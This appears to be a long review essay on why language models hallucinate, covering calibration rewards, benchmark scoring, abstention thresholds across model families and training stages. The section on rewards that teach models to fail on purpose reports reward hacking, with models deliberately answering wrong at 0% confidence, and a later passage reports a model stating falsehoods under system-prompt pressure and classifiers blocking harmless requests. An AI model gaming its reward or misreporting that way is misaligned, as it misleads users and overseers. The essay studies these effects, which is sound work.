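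In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on four leading models with the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA. To reduce hallucinations, they had the models answer each question twice and abstain if they judged the two answers inconsistent.

| Model | Accuracy, without and with the check | Score with k = 1, without and with the check |
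|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71%, 61% | 43, 52 |
| GPT-5 | 49%, 42% | 5, 28 |
| Grok 4 | 49%, 36% | 2, 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37%, 34% | 7, 14 |

For all four models, a developer who looks only at accuracy would reject the check, while one who deducts a point for each mistake would adopt it.

The researchers then put the scoring rule in the prompt. With k = 1, every model's score improved even without the check, and GPT-5's rose from 5 to 18. The models abstained more as k rose, but not nearly enough. With k = 3 and k = 9, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by declining every question.

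With the no-penalty prompt, which told models to make their best guess, Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy rose from 37% to 46%, while the other three models' accuracy changed by at most one percentage point. Claude had evidently been declining to answer questions that it could sometimes get right, and the others had little to gain by guessing more. The experiment used each model's default settings and was not designed to compare developers.

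This argument is weakest where it moves from what tests reward to what developers do. Kalai and colleagues, three of whom work or worked at OpenAI, show what the tests reward, but not that any company rejected a fix because it lowered a score. OpenAI released GPT-5-thinking-mini although it was slightly less accurate on SimpleQA than o4-mini. Several of the ten tests also cover mathematics, code or following instructions, and some are multiple-choice with no option to abstain. A model that learns to attempt every mathematics problem may not also learn to make up facts such as birthdays.

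The list of tests also dates from June 2025. AA-Omniscience has since appeared, and Kalai and colleagues cite Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 for a score that deducts a point for each error. They also concede that leaving the penalty unstated has an advantage, because real users rarely state one either.

A larger problem with this explanation is that every developer faces the same leaderboards. That shared incentive can explain why most models guess too much, but it can explain differences between families only if developers responded to it differently. When the SimpleQA prompt gave no scoring rule, for example, Claude Opus 4.5 left about a third of the questions unanswered, while the other three models left fewer than a tenth.

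### A reward for an accurate percentage

Changing the reward itself gives a more direct test. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to write an answer and then a confidence q between 0 and 1. They call the method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. Its reward is correctness minus the squared error of the confidence:

reward = c − (q − c)²,

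where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer has a chance p of being right, the expected reward is

p[1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p)q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)².

The last form shows that the model does best by reporting q = p, which earns p² on average. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, stating 60% earns an average of 0.36, while stating 100% earns only 0.20. Because p² rises with p, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. In theory, then, the model can report its confidence honestly without losing accuracy.

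But p² is positive for any p above zero, so a guess still earns more expected reward than an abstention that the checker marks as wrong. RLCR rewards a model for stating accurate confidence in its guesses, but not for withholding them.

The team tested the reward on the Qwen2.5-7B base model. They trained one version on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They had removed some of the relevant paragraphs, so the model often lacked the information it needed. They then tested this version on held-out HotpotQA questions and six unrelated datasets.

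| Training | HotpotQA: accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Six other sets: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness reward only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The correctness reward lowered ECE on HotpotQA from 0.53 to 0.37, entirely because accuracy improved. The trained model had an ECE of 0.37, a Brier score of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50, exactly the scores of a model that is right 63% of the time and writes "100%" after every answer. The base model's average confidence was already about 93%, and training removed the little variation in its confidence. On the other six sets, where accuracy hardly changed, ECE got worse.

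RLCR lowered ECE and raised AUROC on both kinds of question, so it did more than lower every confidence percentage. The results were similar when the team trained on 15,000 mathematics problems. On mathematics, ECE was 0.10 with RLCR and 0.26 with the correctness reward, and accuracy was about 73% with both. On the unrelated datasets, RLCR lowered ECE from 0.49 to 0.25 but also reduced accuracy by 1.6 points.

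RLCR also has the model write an analysis of its own uncertainty before it states a percentage. That analysis alone might have produced the improvement, so Damani and colleagues gave the same instructions to the model trained only on correctness. Its ECE on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model without the analysis had an ECE of 0.09, so most of the improvement came from the reward. Leaving out the analysis also cut the average reply from 249 tokens to 113.

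RLCR did not solve poor calibration outside its training data. Its ECE there was still high, at 0.21, and when the model gave several conflicting answers to the same question, its confidence in them often added up to more than 100%.

### Rewards that teach models to fail on purpose

RLCR needs its correctness term. With the squared penalty alone, the best expected reward for an answer with probability p of being correct is −p(1 − p). A model that accurately reports 60% confidence would then get −0.24 on average, while one that deliberately answers wrong and reports 0% confidence would get 0, the highest possible reward.

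In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) showed that this happens in practice. When they trained Qwen2.5 3B with the squared penalty alone, its accuracy on all four question sets fell to almost zero.

Even a reward that includes correctness can fail if the penalty is too heavy. Doubling RLCR's penalty changes the best expected reward to p − 2p(1 − p), or p(2p − 1), which is negative whenever p is below 50%. Compared with the correctness reward, the doubled penalty reduced accuracy on the RLCR paper's version of HotpotQA from 63% to 53% on the easiest questions and from 21% to 10% on the hardest. The model gave up mainly on questions it was likely to get wrong, with replies such as "Unknown" at 0% confidence. On a set of difficult mathematics problems, it gave up on nearly all of them.

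Tan and colleagues call this reward hacking. However, 50% is also the threshold at which AA-Omniscience's net score favours abstaining. A developer who wanted fewer wrong answers might welcome some of this behaviour on HotpotQA, but not the collapse in mathematics.

The team then compared rewards that should not cause this problem, arranging them on a spectrum by how heavily they penalise overconfidence relative to underconfidence. Rewards near one end penalise a model less for stating its confidence 20 points too high than for stating it 20 points too low, and rewards near the other end do the reverse. RLCR is in the middle and penalises both errors equally. The correctness reward penalises neither, but it marks the overconfident end because the rewards that are more lenient on overconfidence approach it as they become more lopsided.

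All of these rewards except the correctness reward are highest when the model states the true probability, so a perfectly trained model would be calibrated under any of them. Real models miss the optimum, and they tended to err in the direction that was penalized less. The researchers found this trend in Qwen2.5 3B, Qwen3 4B and a small version of Google's Gemma 4. The exception was Qwen3 4B on the difficult mathematics problems, where many of its replies broke the required format.

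For Qwen2.5 3B, most of these rewards reduced accuracy only slightly. With RLCR's reward, accuracy stayed within about two points of its level with the correctness reward, at every difficulty level on all four sets. The reward at the underconfident end also did well on three of the sets, but on the difficult mathematics problems it cut accuracy from 53% to 33% at the easiest level and from 42% to 29% at the hardest.

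### Larger models and calibrated judges

*CALIBER*, from researchers at the AI company Cohere, extended the comparison to a 7-billion and a 30-billion-parameter model. In its method, the model states its confidence twice, before reasoning and after answering. The reward compares the first number with the share of the model's attempts at that problem that succeed, and the second with whether that particular answer is right. All the trained versions started from the same checkpoint and learned from the same 30,000 mathematics problems. The table shows ECE for the confidence stated after answering, with accuracy in brackets.

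| Test | Size | Before | Correctness only | RLCR | CALIBER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 7B | 0.208 (76%) | 0.211 (79%) | 0.092 (79%) | 0.028 (78%) |
| Mathematics | 30B | 0.137 (75%) | 0.162 (83%) | 0.029 (83%) | 0.022 (82%) |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 7B | 0.419 (36%) | 0.609 (39%) | 0.149 (39%) | 0.093 (38%) |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 30B | 0.248 (54%) | 0.400 (60%) | 0.130 (43%) | 0.025 (58%) |
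| TriviaQA | 7B | 0.276 (63%) | 0.317 (65%) | 0.161 (64%) | 0.082 (63%) |
| TriviaQA | 30B | 0.298 (53%) | 0.418 (57%) | 0.144 (56%) | 0.111 (57%) |
| SimpleQA | 7B | 0.720 (5%) | 0.789 (5%) | 0.546 (5%) | 0.296 (5%) |
| SimpleQA | 30B | 0.887 (4%) | 0.942 (5%) | 0.437 (5%) | 0.399 (5%) |

The correctness reward raised ECE in all eight comparisons, even though accuracy rose in seven of them. This is stronger evidence of harm than the HotpotQA result. The larger model was also affected, and its scores after this training were again close to those of a model that always states 100% confidence.

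Both calibration rewards reversed the damage. Compared with the correctness reward, CALIBER lowered mathematics accuracy by 0.9 points at 7B and 1.6 points at 30B. RLCR caused a much larger drop in one case, where the 30B model got only 43% of the science questions right, compared with 60% after training on correctness alone. The mathematics figures are slightly too high for every method, because the team used the same test questions to choose which saved version of each model to report. The team did not use the other three sets to make that choice.

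In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) studied calibration in the judge that provides the reward. Their judge, a model with about 26 billion parameters, reads a problem and a solution and gives the probability that the final answer is right, without seeing the answer key. They used this probability as the reward for training a small model, Qwen3-1.7B. The small model's accuracy on 500 competition mathematics problems rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, about the same as the 76.9% it reached when trained with the answer key. With random rewards, it reached only 72.8%.

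When the researchers trained only on problems that the small model mostly failed, the judge overestimated that model's solutions, giving them an average 28% probability of being correct when only 17% were. The trained model reached 74.1%, compared with 75.3% when trained using the answer key.

The judge was fairly well calibrated on the full training set, with an ECE of 0.074, but Agnihotri and Kapoor did not measure the trained model's own confidence. There is little reason to expect its calibration to improve. The reward equals the judge's probability that the answer is right, so any answer with some chance of being right still earns more than an abstention, and the model's stated confidence doesn't affect the reward.

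### Reasoning models look better in some tests and worse in others

Training with rewards for correct answers produced the current generation of reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer. If these rewards harm calibration, reasoning models should be worse calibrated than ordinary chat models, but studies disagree on whether they are.

The best evidence in their favour is in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025), which compared six reasoning models with ordinary chat models built on the same four 32-billion-parameter models. The models stated their confidence by choosing one of ten bands, from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". In 33 of 36 comparisons, the reasoning model had better ECE, Brier score and AUROC.

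Differences in accuracy explain some of these gaps, as they do in other comparisons of reasoning modes, but not all of them. On TriviaQA, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and a reasoning version trained on answers from DeepSeek's R1 answered 72% and 73% of questions correctly, but their ECEs were 0.129 and 0.042. The ordinary model put over 80% of its answers in the top two confidence bands. On another set of factual questions, the reasoning version of the Chinese model GLM-4 was seven percentage points less accurate than the ordinary version but had a lower ECE, 0.209 against 0.246.

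Yoon and colleagues attribute the gains to "slow thinking", in which a model considers alternatives and revisits earlier steps. Calibration improved steadily as the reasoning went on, and got worse when they removed the slow thinking. Ordinary models also became better calibrated when prompted with examples of slow thinking.

In *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested four reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3-mini, and found that they often stated more than 85% confidence even when they were wrong. The study included no ordinary chat models, so it doesn't show whether reasoning models are more overconfident than chat models.

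The same team varied how long Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini reasoned. On GPQA, longer reasoning increased accuracy by 10.8% and reduced ECE by 5.5%. On SimpleQA, where longer reasoning hardly improved accuracy, ECE rose. SimpleQA asks about obscure facts, and a model can't work out a fact it never learned, but searching longer for reasons can still make it more confident in a wrong answer. If the GPQA figures are percentage points, confidence rose there too, by about five points, but accuracy rose more.

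*Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025) also reports more overconfidence with longer reasoning, but on a different task. It compared models' confidence when judging statements about climate science with the levels that human experts had assigned. A model can differ from the experts and still accurately estimate its own chance of giving a right answer.

Yoon and colleagues compare finished models that differ in both their training and the way they answer. Mei and colleagues vary only the length of reasoning in a model that has already been trained. Damani and colleagues change only the reward, as does *CALIBER*, so only these two studies directly test whether correctness rewards harm calibration. In their experiments, the rewards did harm it, at least for stated confidence on questions outside the training material.

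Both effects can be real, because careful reasoning can give a model better grounds for a percentage even if rewards for correctness make the percentage it states less reliable. The models also reasoned for very different lengths. Damani's model, after training on correctness alone, wrote an average of only 92 tokens per HotpotQA question, which leaves little room for the reconsideration that Yoon and colleagues describe.

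### From small open models to the leading families

The experiments with RLCR, *CALIBER* and the spectrum of rewards show that reward design changes calibration in open models of up to 30 billion parameters. The models compared in each experiment had the same starting point and training questions, so the reward is the likely cause. The effects are also large. On TriviaQA, the 30B model's ECE was 0.418 with one reward and 0.111 with another, a bigger difference than the gap between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 in Ghosh and Panday's comparison.

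It is still an assumption that rewards explain the differences in calibration between GPT, Claude and Gemini. For that to be true, their developers must have used different rewards or given correctness rewards a different share of training, and they don't publish enough for outsiders to check. Leading models also go through more training stages than these experiments included, and a later stage could undo or strengthen the correctness reward's effect.

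The arithmetic narrows down which rewards could explain which differences. A reward like RLCR's could make one family's stated confidence more accurate than another's, but it would not by itself stop a model from guessing. Google's hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience fell from about 88% to 15% on the original questions, and explaining that fall would require something that makes abstaining worthwhile, such as a penalty for errors or credit for "I don't know". Such a penalty would not necessarily make a model's stated confidence more accurate.

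## The case that each lab sets how readily its models say "I don't know"

Two models can be equally confident in an answer, yet one gives it and the other says "I don't know". Some of the difference between model families may therefore come from how confident a model must be before it answers. On this view, each lab's training sets that threshold, deliberately or not, and a new release can raise or lower it a lot.

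### The same beliefs, different results

Suppose a model is asked 100 questions. It has a 90% chance of being right on 40 of them, 50% on another 30 and 10% on the last 30, and its confidence matches those chances exactly. The table shows the expected results of four policies for when to answer, scored by AA-Omniscience's rules.

| The model answers when its confidence is | Right | Wrong | Declined | Hallucination rate | Net score |
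|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| at any level | 54 | 46 | 0 | 100% | 8 |
| 50% or more | 51 | 19 | 30 | 39% | 32 |
| 60% or more | 36 | 4 | 60 | 6% | 32 |
| 95% or more | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0% | 0 |

If the model answers every question, its hallucination rate is 100%, because all its misses are wrong answers. If it declines to answer when its confidence is below 60%, the rate drops to 6%. Its calibration is perfect in every row, since it would give the same confidence for each of the hundred questions if asked.

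The threshold can also stay the same while the model's confidence changes. Suppose a second model is right just as often but overestimates its chances on the middle group, putting them at 70% instead of 50%. With a threshold of 60%, it answers those 30 questions too, and its hallucination rate is 39% instead of 6%. So a high rate can come from a low threshold or from overconfidence, and the rate alone doesn't show which.

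A model's knowledge also affects its hallucination rate, and learning more can raise it. If the first model learned enough to be right 90% of the time on the 30 hardest questions, it would answer 70 questions at the same 60% threshold and get 63 right and 7 wrong. Its hallucination rate would triple, from 6% to 19%, even though it was no more willing to guess. This is because it would now get most of the questions it used to decline right, and right answers don't count toward the rate.

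### What changed from one version to the next

Comparisons within a family are more useful here than comparisons between companies, because successive models are more likely to share a base. For example, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) describes the model as "based on Gemini 3 Pro" and refers readers to the older model's card for its architecture and training data. Gemini 3.1 Pro's hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience was 50%, down from 88% for Gemini 3 Pro, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview* (2026). Accuracy stayed about the same, at 53%.

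OpenAI's small models changed even more on SimpleQA. Kalai and colleagues reported that GPT-5-thinking-mini declined about half of the questions, while o4-mini declined almost none.

Claude moved the other way, with its hallucination rate rising from 63.6% for Claude Fable 5 to 72.6% for Claude Fable 5.1, while its accuracy rose from 65.4% to 67.2% (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The table shows all of these changes on a common scale. Its wrong-answer figures for Gemini are accuracy minus net score, taken from an early 2026 Artificial Analysis leaderboard that lists slightly higher accuracy for both models. The figures for Claude are calculated from accuracy and hallucination rate.

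| Change | Test | Right, per 100 | Wrong, per 100 | Declined or partly right, per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro to 3.1 Pro | AA-Omniscience | 56 to 55 | 40 to 22 | 4 to 23 |
| o4-mini to GPT-5-thinking-mini | SimpleQA | 24 to 22 | 75 to 26 | 1 to 52 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus to Fable 5.1 | AA-Omniscience | 36 to 67 | 31 to 24 | 33 to 9 |
| Claude Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 | AA-Omniscience | 65 to 67 | 22 to 24 | 13 to 9 |

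Per hundred questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave about 19 fewer answers than its predecessor but only one fewer right answer. GPT-5-thinking-mini gave 51 fewer answers than o4-mini and two fewer right ones. If the newer models knew about as much as the older ones, the answers they stopped giving had been right only about 5% of the time. Both companies thus removed many guesses that were nearly always wrong. Declining at random would have removed the same share of right answers as of wrong ones.

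Claude Fable 5.1's extra answers were right much more often than the answers that Gemini and GPT stopped giving. Per hundred questions, Fable 5.1 gave 1.8 more right answers and 1.8 more wrong ones than Fable 5, so its net score stayed level. Some of the new right answers may reflect new knowledge. If none do, Fable 5.1 started answering questions it had a roughly even chance of getting right, and answering such questions doesn't change a model's AA-Omniscience score on average.

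In the longer comparison, from Claude 4.1 Opus to Fable 5.1, the hallucination rate rose from 48% to 73%, but the number of wrong answers fell. Fable 5.1 has far more knowledge, so it misses about half as many questions, but it says "I don't know" to few of those, which is why the rate rose. Some of the rise could have happened at a constant threshold, as in the example of the model that learned the hardest questions.

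Anthropic's own test is evidence that the model's behaviour really changed between versions 5 and 5.1. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with more permissive safeguards in Mythos. On the public AA-Omniscience questions, Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 and gave more right and more wrong answers. Its net score was 0.57 on a scale from −1 to 1, slightly below Mythos 5's, but the difference was within the margin of error.

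The cheaper Claude models show the same trend. The news site The Decoder reported that Claude Opus 5 gained seven points in net score over Opus 4.8 but answered more often when uncertain. Fable 5 had the highest accuracy and net score at its launch, but *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, listed it only 15th for avoiding hallucinations.

Models in the same family and generation can have different thresholds for saying "I don't know." In the 2026 SimpleQA experiment by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, the full-size GPT-5 left only about 7% of the questions unanswered, judging by its accuracy and net score, while GPT-5-thinking-mini had left about half unanswered in a different test run. The exact gap may not be reliable because the runs were separate, but a small difference in the prompt is unlikely to explain a gap this large. Descriptions of "GPT" as guessing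 a lot or "Claude" as cautious should therefore specify the model and release.

### How a model learns to decline

Pretraining does little to teach a model to say "I don't know", because people mostly write web pages and books about things they know. Developers have to teach the habit afterwards. The simplest way is to show the model examples of declining, but it is hard to choose the right questions for them. Some models can answer questions that others can't, so a fixed list of "unanswerable" questions would teach some models to decline things they know and others to guess.

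Meta's stated aim in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) was to have Llama 3 answer only what it knows, without trying to teach it new facts. Meta took passages from the pretraining data and had Llama 3 write a factual question about each one. Llama 3 then answered each question several times without the passage, and a second copy of the model checked the answers against the passage. When the answers were informative but consistently wrong, Meta had the model write a refusal and added it to the training data.

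The developer's definition of "consistently" wrong sets the threshold for saying "I don't know". Suppose the model answers each question ten times. If the developer adds a refusal to the training data only when all ten answers are wrong, a question the model has a 50% chance of getting right each time will almost never qualify, and one with a 10% chance will qualify about a third of the time. If the rule is instead fewer than six right answers, the model learns to decline most of the questions in both groups. The two rules would produce models with the same knowledge but very different hallucination rates.

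In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic traced the effects of this sort of training inside Claude 3.5 Haiku. They identified "features", patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognisable concepts. One group of features represents being unable to answer. These are active by default when a user asks the assistant a question, and they lead the model to decline. Other features respond to names the model recognises and suppress the "can't answer" group.

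The team tested this by asking the model which sport Michael Jordan plays, and it answered basketball. When they asked the same about Michael Batkin, a name they had made up, it declined to answer. They then repeated the Batkin question with the features for known answers artificially switched on, and the model said he plays chess. This is better evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the model's internal activity and saw its answer change.

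The mechanism also fails without any intervention. Asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model gave the title of a famous paper that he did not write. It evidently recognised his name, which suppressed its default "I don't know", but did not have the fact it needed. The model usually knows the answer when it is familiar with a subject, and it guesses when it recognises the subject but doesn't know the answer.

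A model trained on more text recognises more names, so something like the Haiku mechanism would suppress its default "I don't know" more often and lead it to guess, even on questions whose answers it never learned. That could contribute to the rise in Claude's hallucination rate without any decision by Anthropic. This is only a hypothesis, because the research covered one small model from 2024 and its method explained only some of the prompts tested.

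### What the labs' documents ask for

Several developers publish documents on how their models should behave, and these documents might explain why some models say "I don't know" more readily than others. According to Kalai and colleagues, OpenAI's Model Spec sets out a preference for indicating uncertainty or asking for clarification over giving confident information that may be wrong. They also describe abstaining as part of humility, one of OpenAI's core values.

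The first version of the Model Spec, from 2024, ranked five outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer.

That ranking doesn't determine the threshold, because it doesn't specify how far apart the outcomes are. Suppose a confident right answer is worth 2 points, a hedged right answer 1.5, no answer 0, a hedged wrong answer −1 and a confident wrong answer −4. A model with an accurate sense of its chances should then decline to answer when its chance of being right is below 40%, hedge between 40% and about 86%, and answer plainly above that. If a hedged wrong answer is worth −0.1 instead, the order is the same, but the model should start hedging at about 6%. On the 100 questions in the earlier example, it would decline 30 under the first set of values and none under the second.

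Anthropic's constitution, which describes the character and values the company wants Claude to have, says Claude should hold calibrated uncertainty and acknowledge when it doesn't know something. It also treats unhelpful answers as a drawback in themselves, which favors answering when Claude has a fair chance of being right. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an unofficial summary of the system card for the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, lists not guessing at low confidence among the properties Anthropic evaluated, but neither text gives a numerical threshold for "low".

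Google's card for Gemini 3.1 Pro is less explicit. It reports automated evaluations of safety, refusal tone and unjustified refusals, but its text sets no standard for when the model should admit ignorance. This is surprising because the model had one of the largest recorded drops in hallucination rate.

Written policy therefore explains little of the ranking. OpenAI and Anthropic ask much the same of their models, yet the models have differed widely. Of the AA-Omniscience questions that GPT-5 did not answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer to about four fifths instead of abstaining, despite the Model Spec. Anthropic describes the constitution as the target of post-training for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, but the model still abstains less than its predecessor. If labs do set the threshold for abstaining, they do so through training data, rewards and the choice of which version to release,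 and the public documents are too general to reveal that threshold.

Honesty also has several parts that can change independently. In Anthropic's automated audit, Mythos 5.1 misrepresented files and user requests less often than earlier models and made fewer false claims about having finished a task. On MASK, which tests whether a model will contradict its own stated beliefs under pressure, it did worse than the Claude models released since Mythos Preview. The decline came mainly from cases where the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) included a request for a falsehood that the model judged to be low in harm, such as a claim that the moon landing was fake. So a company can improve one kind of honesty in a release that also makes its model less likely to admit ignorance.

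The same holds for calibration outside factual recall. In a biology exercise for the next model, Mythos 5.2, human teams used the model to plan research. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's judgment that the model was "poorly calibrated with regard to novelty". It overestimated the novelty of small variations on existing work, and changing its threshold for answering trivia questions would not fix that.

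### Safety refusals in the results

A safety refusal, made because a request looks harmful, isn't evidence of what a model knows. But the AA-Omniscience index doesn't penalize refusals, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5.5 (max with fallback)*, so a safety refusal can score the same as an honest "I don't know".

A model's hallucination rate and its safety refusals can change independently. Between Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro, the hallucination rate fell by 38 points, while Google DeepMind's measure of unjustified refusals changed by only 0.08%. That measure uses borderline requests, not obscure facts, so it does not directly test refusals on the AA-Omniscience questions. But the small change makes it unlikely that a general increase in safety refusals explains the newer model's lower hallucination rate.

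The problem is greater for recent Claude models because flagged requests fall back to another model. Separate programs called classifiers screen requests to the Fable models for dangerous biology, cyberattacks and similar subjects. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic tested fallback to Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity and to Opus 5 on biology and AI research. Anthropic accepts that its classifiers will block some harmless requests, although fewer than when Fable 5 launched.

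Fable 5's classifiers often caught harmless requests. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, writes that a very broad range of biology questions sent users to Opus 4.8. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, another DeepLearning.AI article, says the evaluation company Vals AI reported refusals on nearly all of its biology and cybersecurity questions. Fallback affected about 8% of tasks in tests by Artificial Analysis, while Anthropic gave an average of fewer than 5% of sessions. Tests of expert knowledge contain more science than ordinary conversations do, so they set off the classifiers more often.

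Testers handle these cases differently. Artificial Analysis keeps the fallback model's answers, so its scores for Fable reflect a mix of models. Vals AI published two sets of scores, one that included the fallback answers and one that counted every refusal as a failure. This choice affects measures such as the hallucination rate. For example, a model without safeguards might get 60 of 100 questions right, get 30 wrong and decline 10. A classifier might then block eight of the 100 questions, five that the model would have got right and three that it would have got wrong.

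| Treatment of the eight blocked questions | Right | Wrong | Declined | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tester switches the safeguards off | 60 | 30 | 10 | 75% | 30 |
| Each block counts as declining | 55 | 27 | 18 | 60% | 28 |
| A more cautious model gets three right and one wrong, and declines four | 58 | 28 | 14 | 67% | 30 |
| Each block counts as a wrong answer | 55 | 35 | 10 | 78% | 20 |

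The same model's hallucination rate ranges from 60% to 78%, even though its knowledge and its threshold for answering stay the same. Counting blocked responses as abstentions makes the model look more likely to say "I don't know" than it is.

The effect is probably smaller for Fable 5.1. Opus 5, one of its fallback models, attempts 87.8% of AA-Omniscience questions, compared with 93.4% for Fable 5.1, according to Artificial Analysis. Fallback therefore probably makes Fable 5.1 look slightly more reticent than it is. But it can't explain why Fable 5.1 gave about 24 wrong answers per hundred questions while Google's Gemini 4 Argon gave about 8. Even if fallback models answered 8% of the questions and got them all wrong, Fable 5.1 itself would still have given about 16 wrong answers per hundred questions, twice as many as Argon.

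Fallback also can't explain why Claude abstains less than it used to, because Anthropic ran its own factual test on Mythos 5.1, the configuration without those safeguards, and found the same change from the previous generation. Comparisons between companies are still less certain than those within the Claude family, particularly in health and science. Artificial Analysis also tested Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2 with fallback switched on, so the newest results are still blended.

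### What declining costs

Abstaining helps users who would have believed a wrong answer but hurts those who would have received a right one, so the balance depends on which answers the model withholds. In the 100-question example, answering only at 50% confidence or more, rather than answering everything, removes 27 wrong answers and three right ones. Raising the threshold to 60% removes 15 more wrong answers, but also 15 more right ones.

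The recorded changes in Gemini and GPT resemble the first of these steps, while an earlier Claude model seems to have been nearer the second. In the 2026 SimpleQA experiment, Claude Opus 4.5 declined to answer a third of the questions, and its accuracy rose nine percentage points when the prompt told it to guess. If it then attempted every question, it correctly answered more than a quarter of those it had previously declined. The comparable figure for GPT-5-thinking-mini is about 4%, but that comes from comparing it with an older model, not from changing the prompt.

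On this view, Google and Anthropic could have had good reasons to move in opposite directions. Gemini was giving many answers that were almost certain to be wrong, and Claude was withholding a fair number that were right. The results so far favour Google's change, which raised Gemini's net score by 17 points, while the step from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 left Claude's unchanged. But net score gives equal weight to the harm of a wrong answer and the benefit of a right one. Someone looking for leads to check may prefer Fable 5.1's extra answers, but someone looking up a drug dose would not.

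No single default suits both users. A prompt can ask for more or less caution, but the leading models in that SimpleQA experiment responded too weakly to stated penalties, so much of the lab's default remains regardless of what the user asks for. A model loses little by admitting that it can't recall an obscure fact if it can search for the answer, but without search it has no other way to provide one. AA-Omniscience and similar closed-book tests measure only how models behave without search.

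A very low hallucination rate doesn't prove that a model is good at judging when to answer. The small model MiniCPM5-1B led a 2026 leaderboard by Artificial Analysis with a rate of 1%. A model can reach that rate by declining only the questions it would get wrong, or by declining almost every question. Accuracy, which is reported alongside the rate, helps distinguish the two, because a model that declines almost everything gets almost nothing right.

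Implausible rates are also worth checking against earlier results. Artificial Analysis's early 2026 leaderboard lists Claude 4.1 Opus at 0%, but in November 2025 the company published a rate of 48% for the same model, which was then answering nearly a third of all questions incorrectly. The change is more likely due to different settings or an error in the records than to the model no longer making mistakes.

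## Whether the damage starts with instruction tuning or with reward training

Most chat models go through instruction tuning and then reward training, which here means preference training, correctness rewards or both. Instruction tuning keeps the next-token objective that calibrates base models, so in theory reward training is more likely to cause the damage. Studies that measured the same model at several stages have conflicting results.

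### Studies that separate the stages

*On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) attributes the damage to instruction tuning. The researchers started from Meta's LLaMA-7B and measured confidence from token probabilities on three tasks: continuing ordinary text, giving the first token of a name in a Wikipedia passage, and answering MMLU questions. Instruction tuning generally raised ECE, most of all with Alpaca, a set of 52,000 requests and answers generated by an OpenAI model. Accuracy stayed fairly stable, so changes in accuracy can't explain the increase. When the researchers then trained the Alpaca-tuned model using RLHF with PPO, ECE barely changed.

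The PPO result is weaker evidence than it looks. To save computing power, the team ran PPO with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the model's original weights and trains a small set of added ones. LoRA prevented most of the damage when the team used it for instruction tuning, so PPO might have done more harm if it had updated all the model's weights.

Nakkiran and colleagues got the opposite result from three versions of Mistral 7B: the base model, an instruction-tuned version called Zephyr, and a Zephyr version further trained with DPO. They measured confidence by sampling replies and grouping them by meaning. The DPO version was badly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated. This matches the theory, but the evidence comes from a single line of models.

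In a third experiment, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) trained three copies of Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a finished model, on the same data. One copy received supervised training (the same method as instruction tuning), another received DPO, and the third received GRPO, a common algorithm for correctness rewards. In *Know When You're Wrong*, they argue that next-token training produces calibrated confidence and that reward training produces overconfidence. They measured confidence as the probability the model gave to its chosen option or, on open questions, to "Yes" when asked whether its answer was correct. The table shows averages across seven sets of questions.

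| Further training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| Supervised | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

Supervised training lowered ECE a great deal, and the two kinds of reward training lowered it by a smaller amount. Xie and colleagues attribute the smaller improvements to higher accuracy. That doesn't explain DPO's result on TriviaQA, where accuracy fell from 54.2% to 53.3% and ECE still fell from 0.255 to 0.172. The drop in DPO's average AUROC comes almost entirely from grade-school mathematics, where the model made few mistakes to begin with.

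According to Xie and colleagues, Qwen3-4B-Instruct had been through GRPO before they started, so more reward training may not have been able to make its calibration much worse. Their experiment shows that supervised training can repair an overconfident model. The claim that rewards caused the overconfidence rests mainly on the theory that reward training sharpens a model's probabilities.

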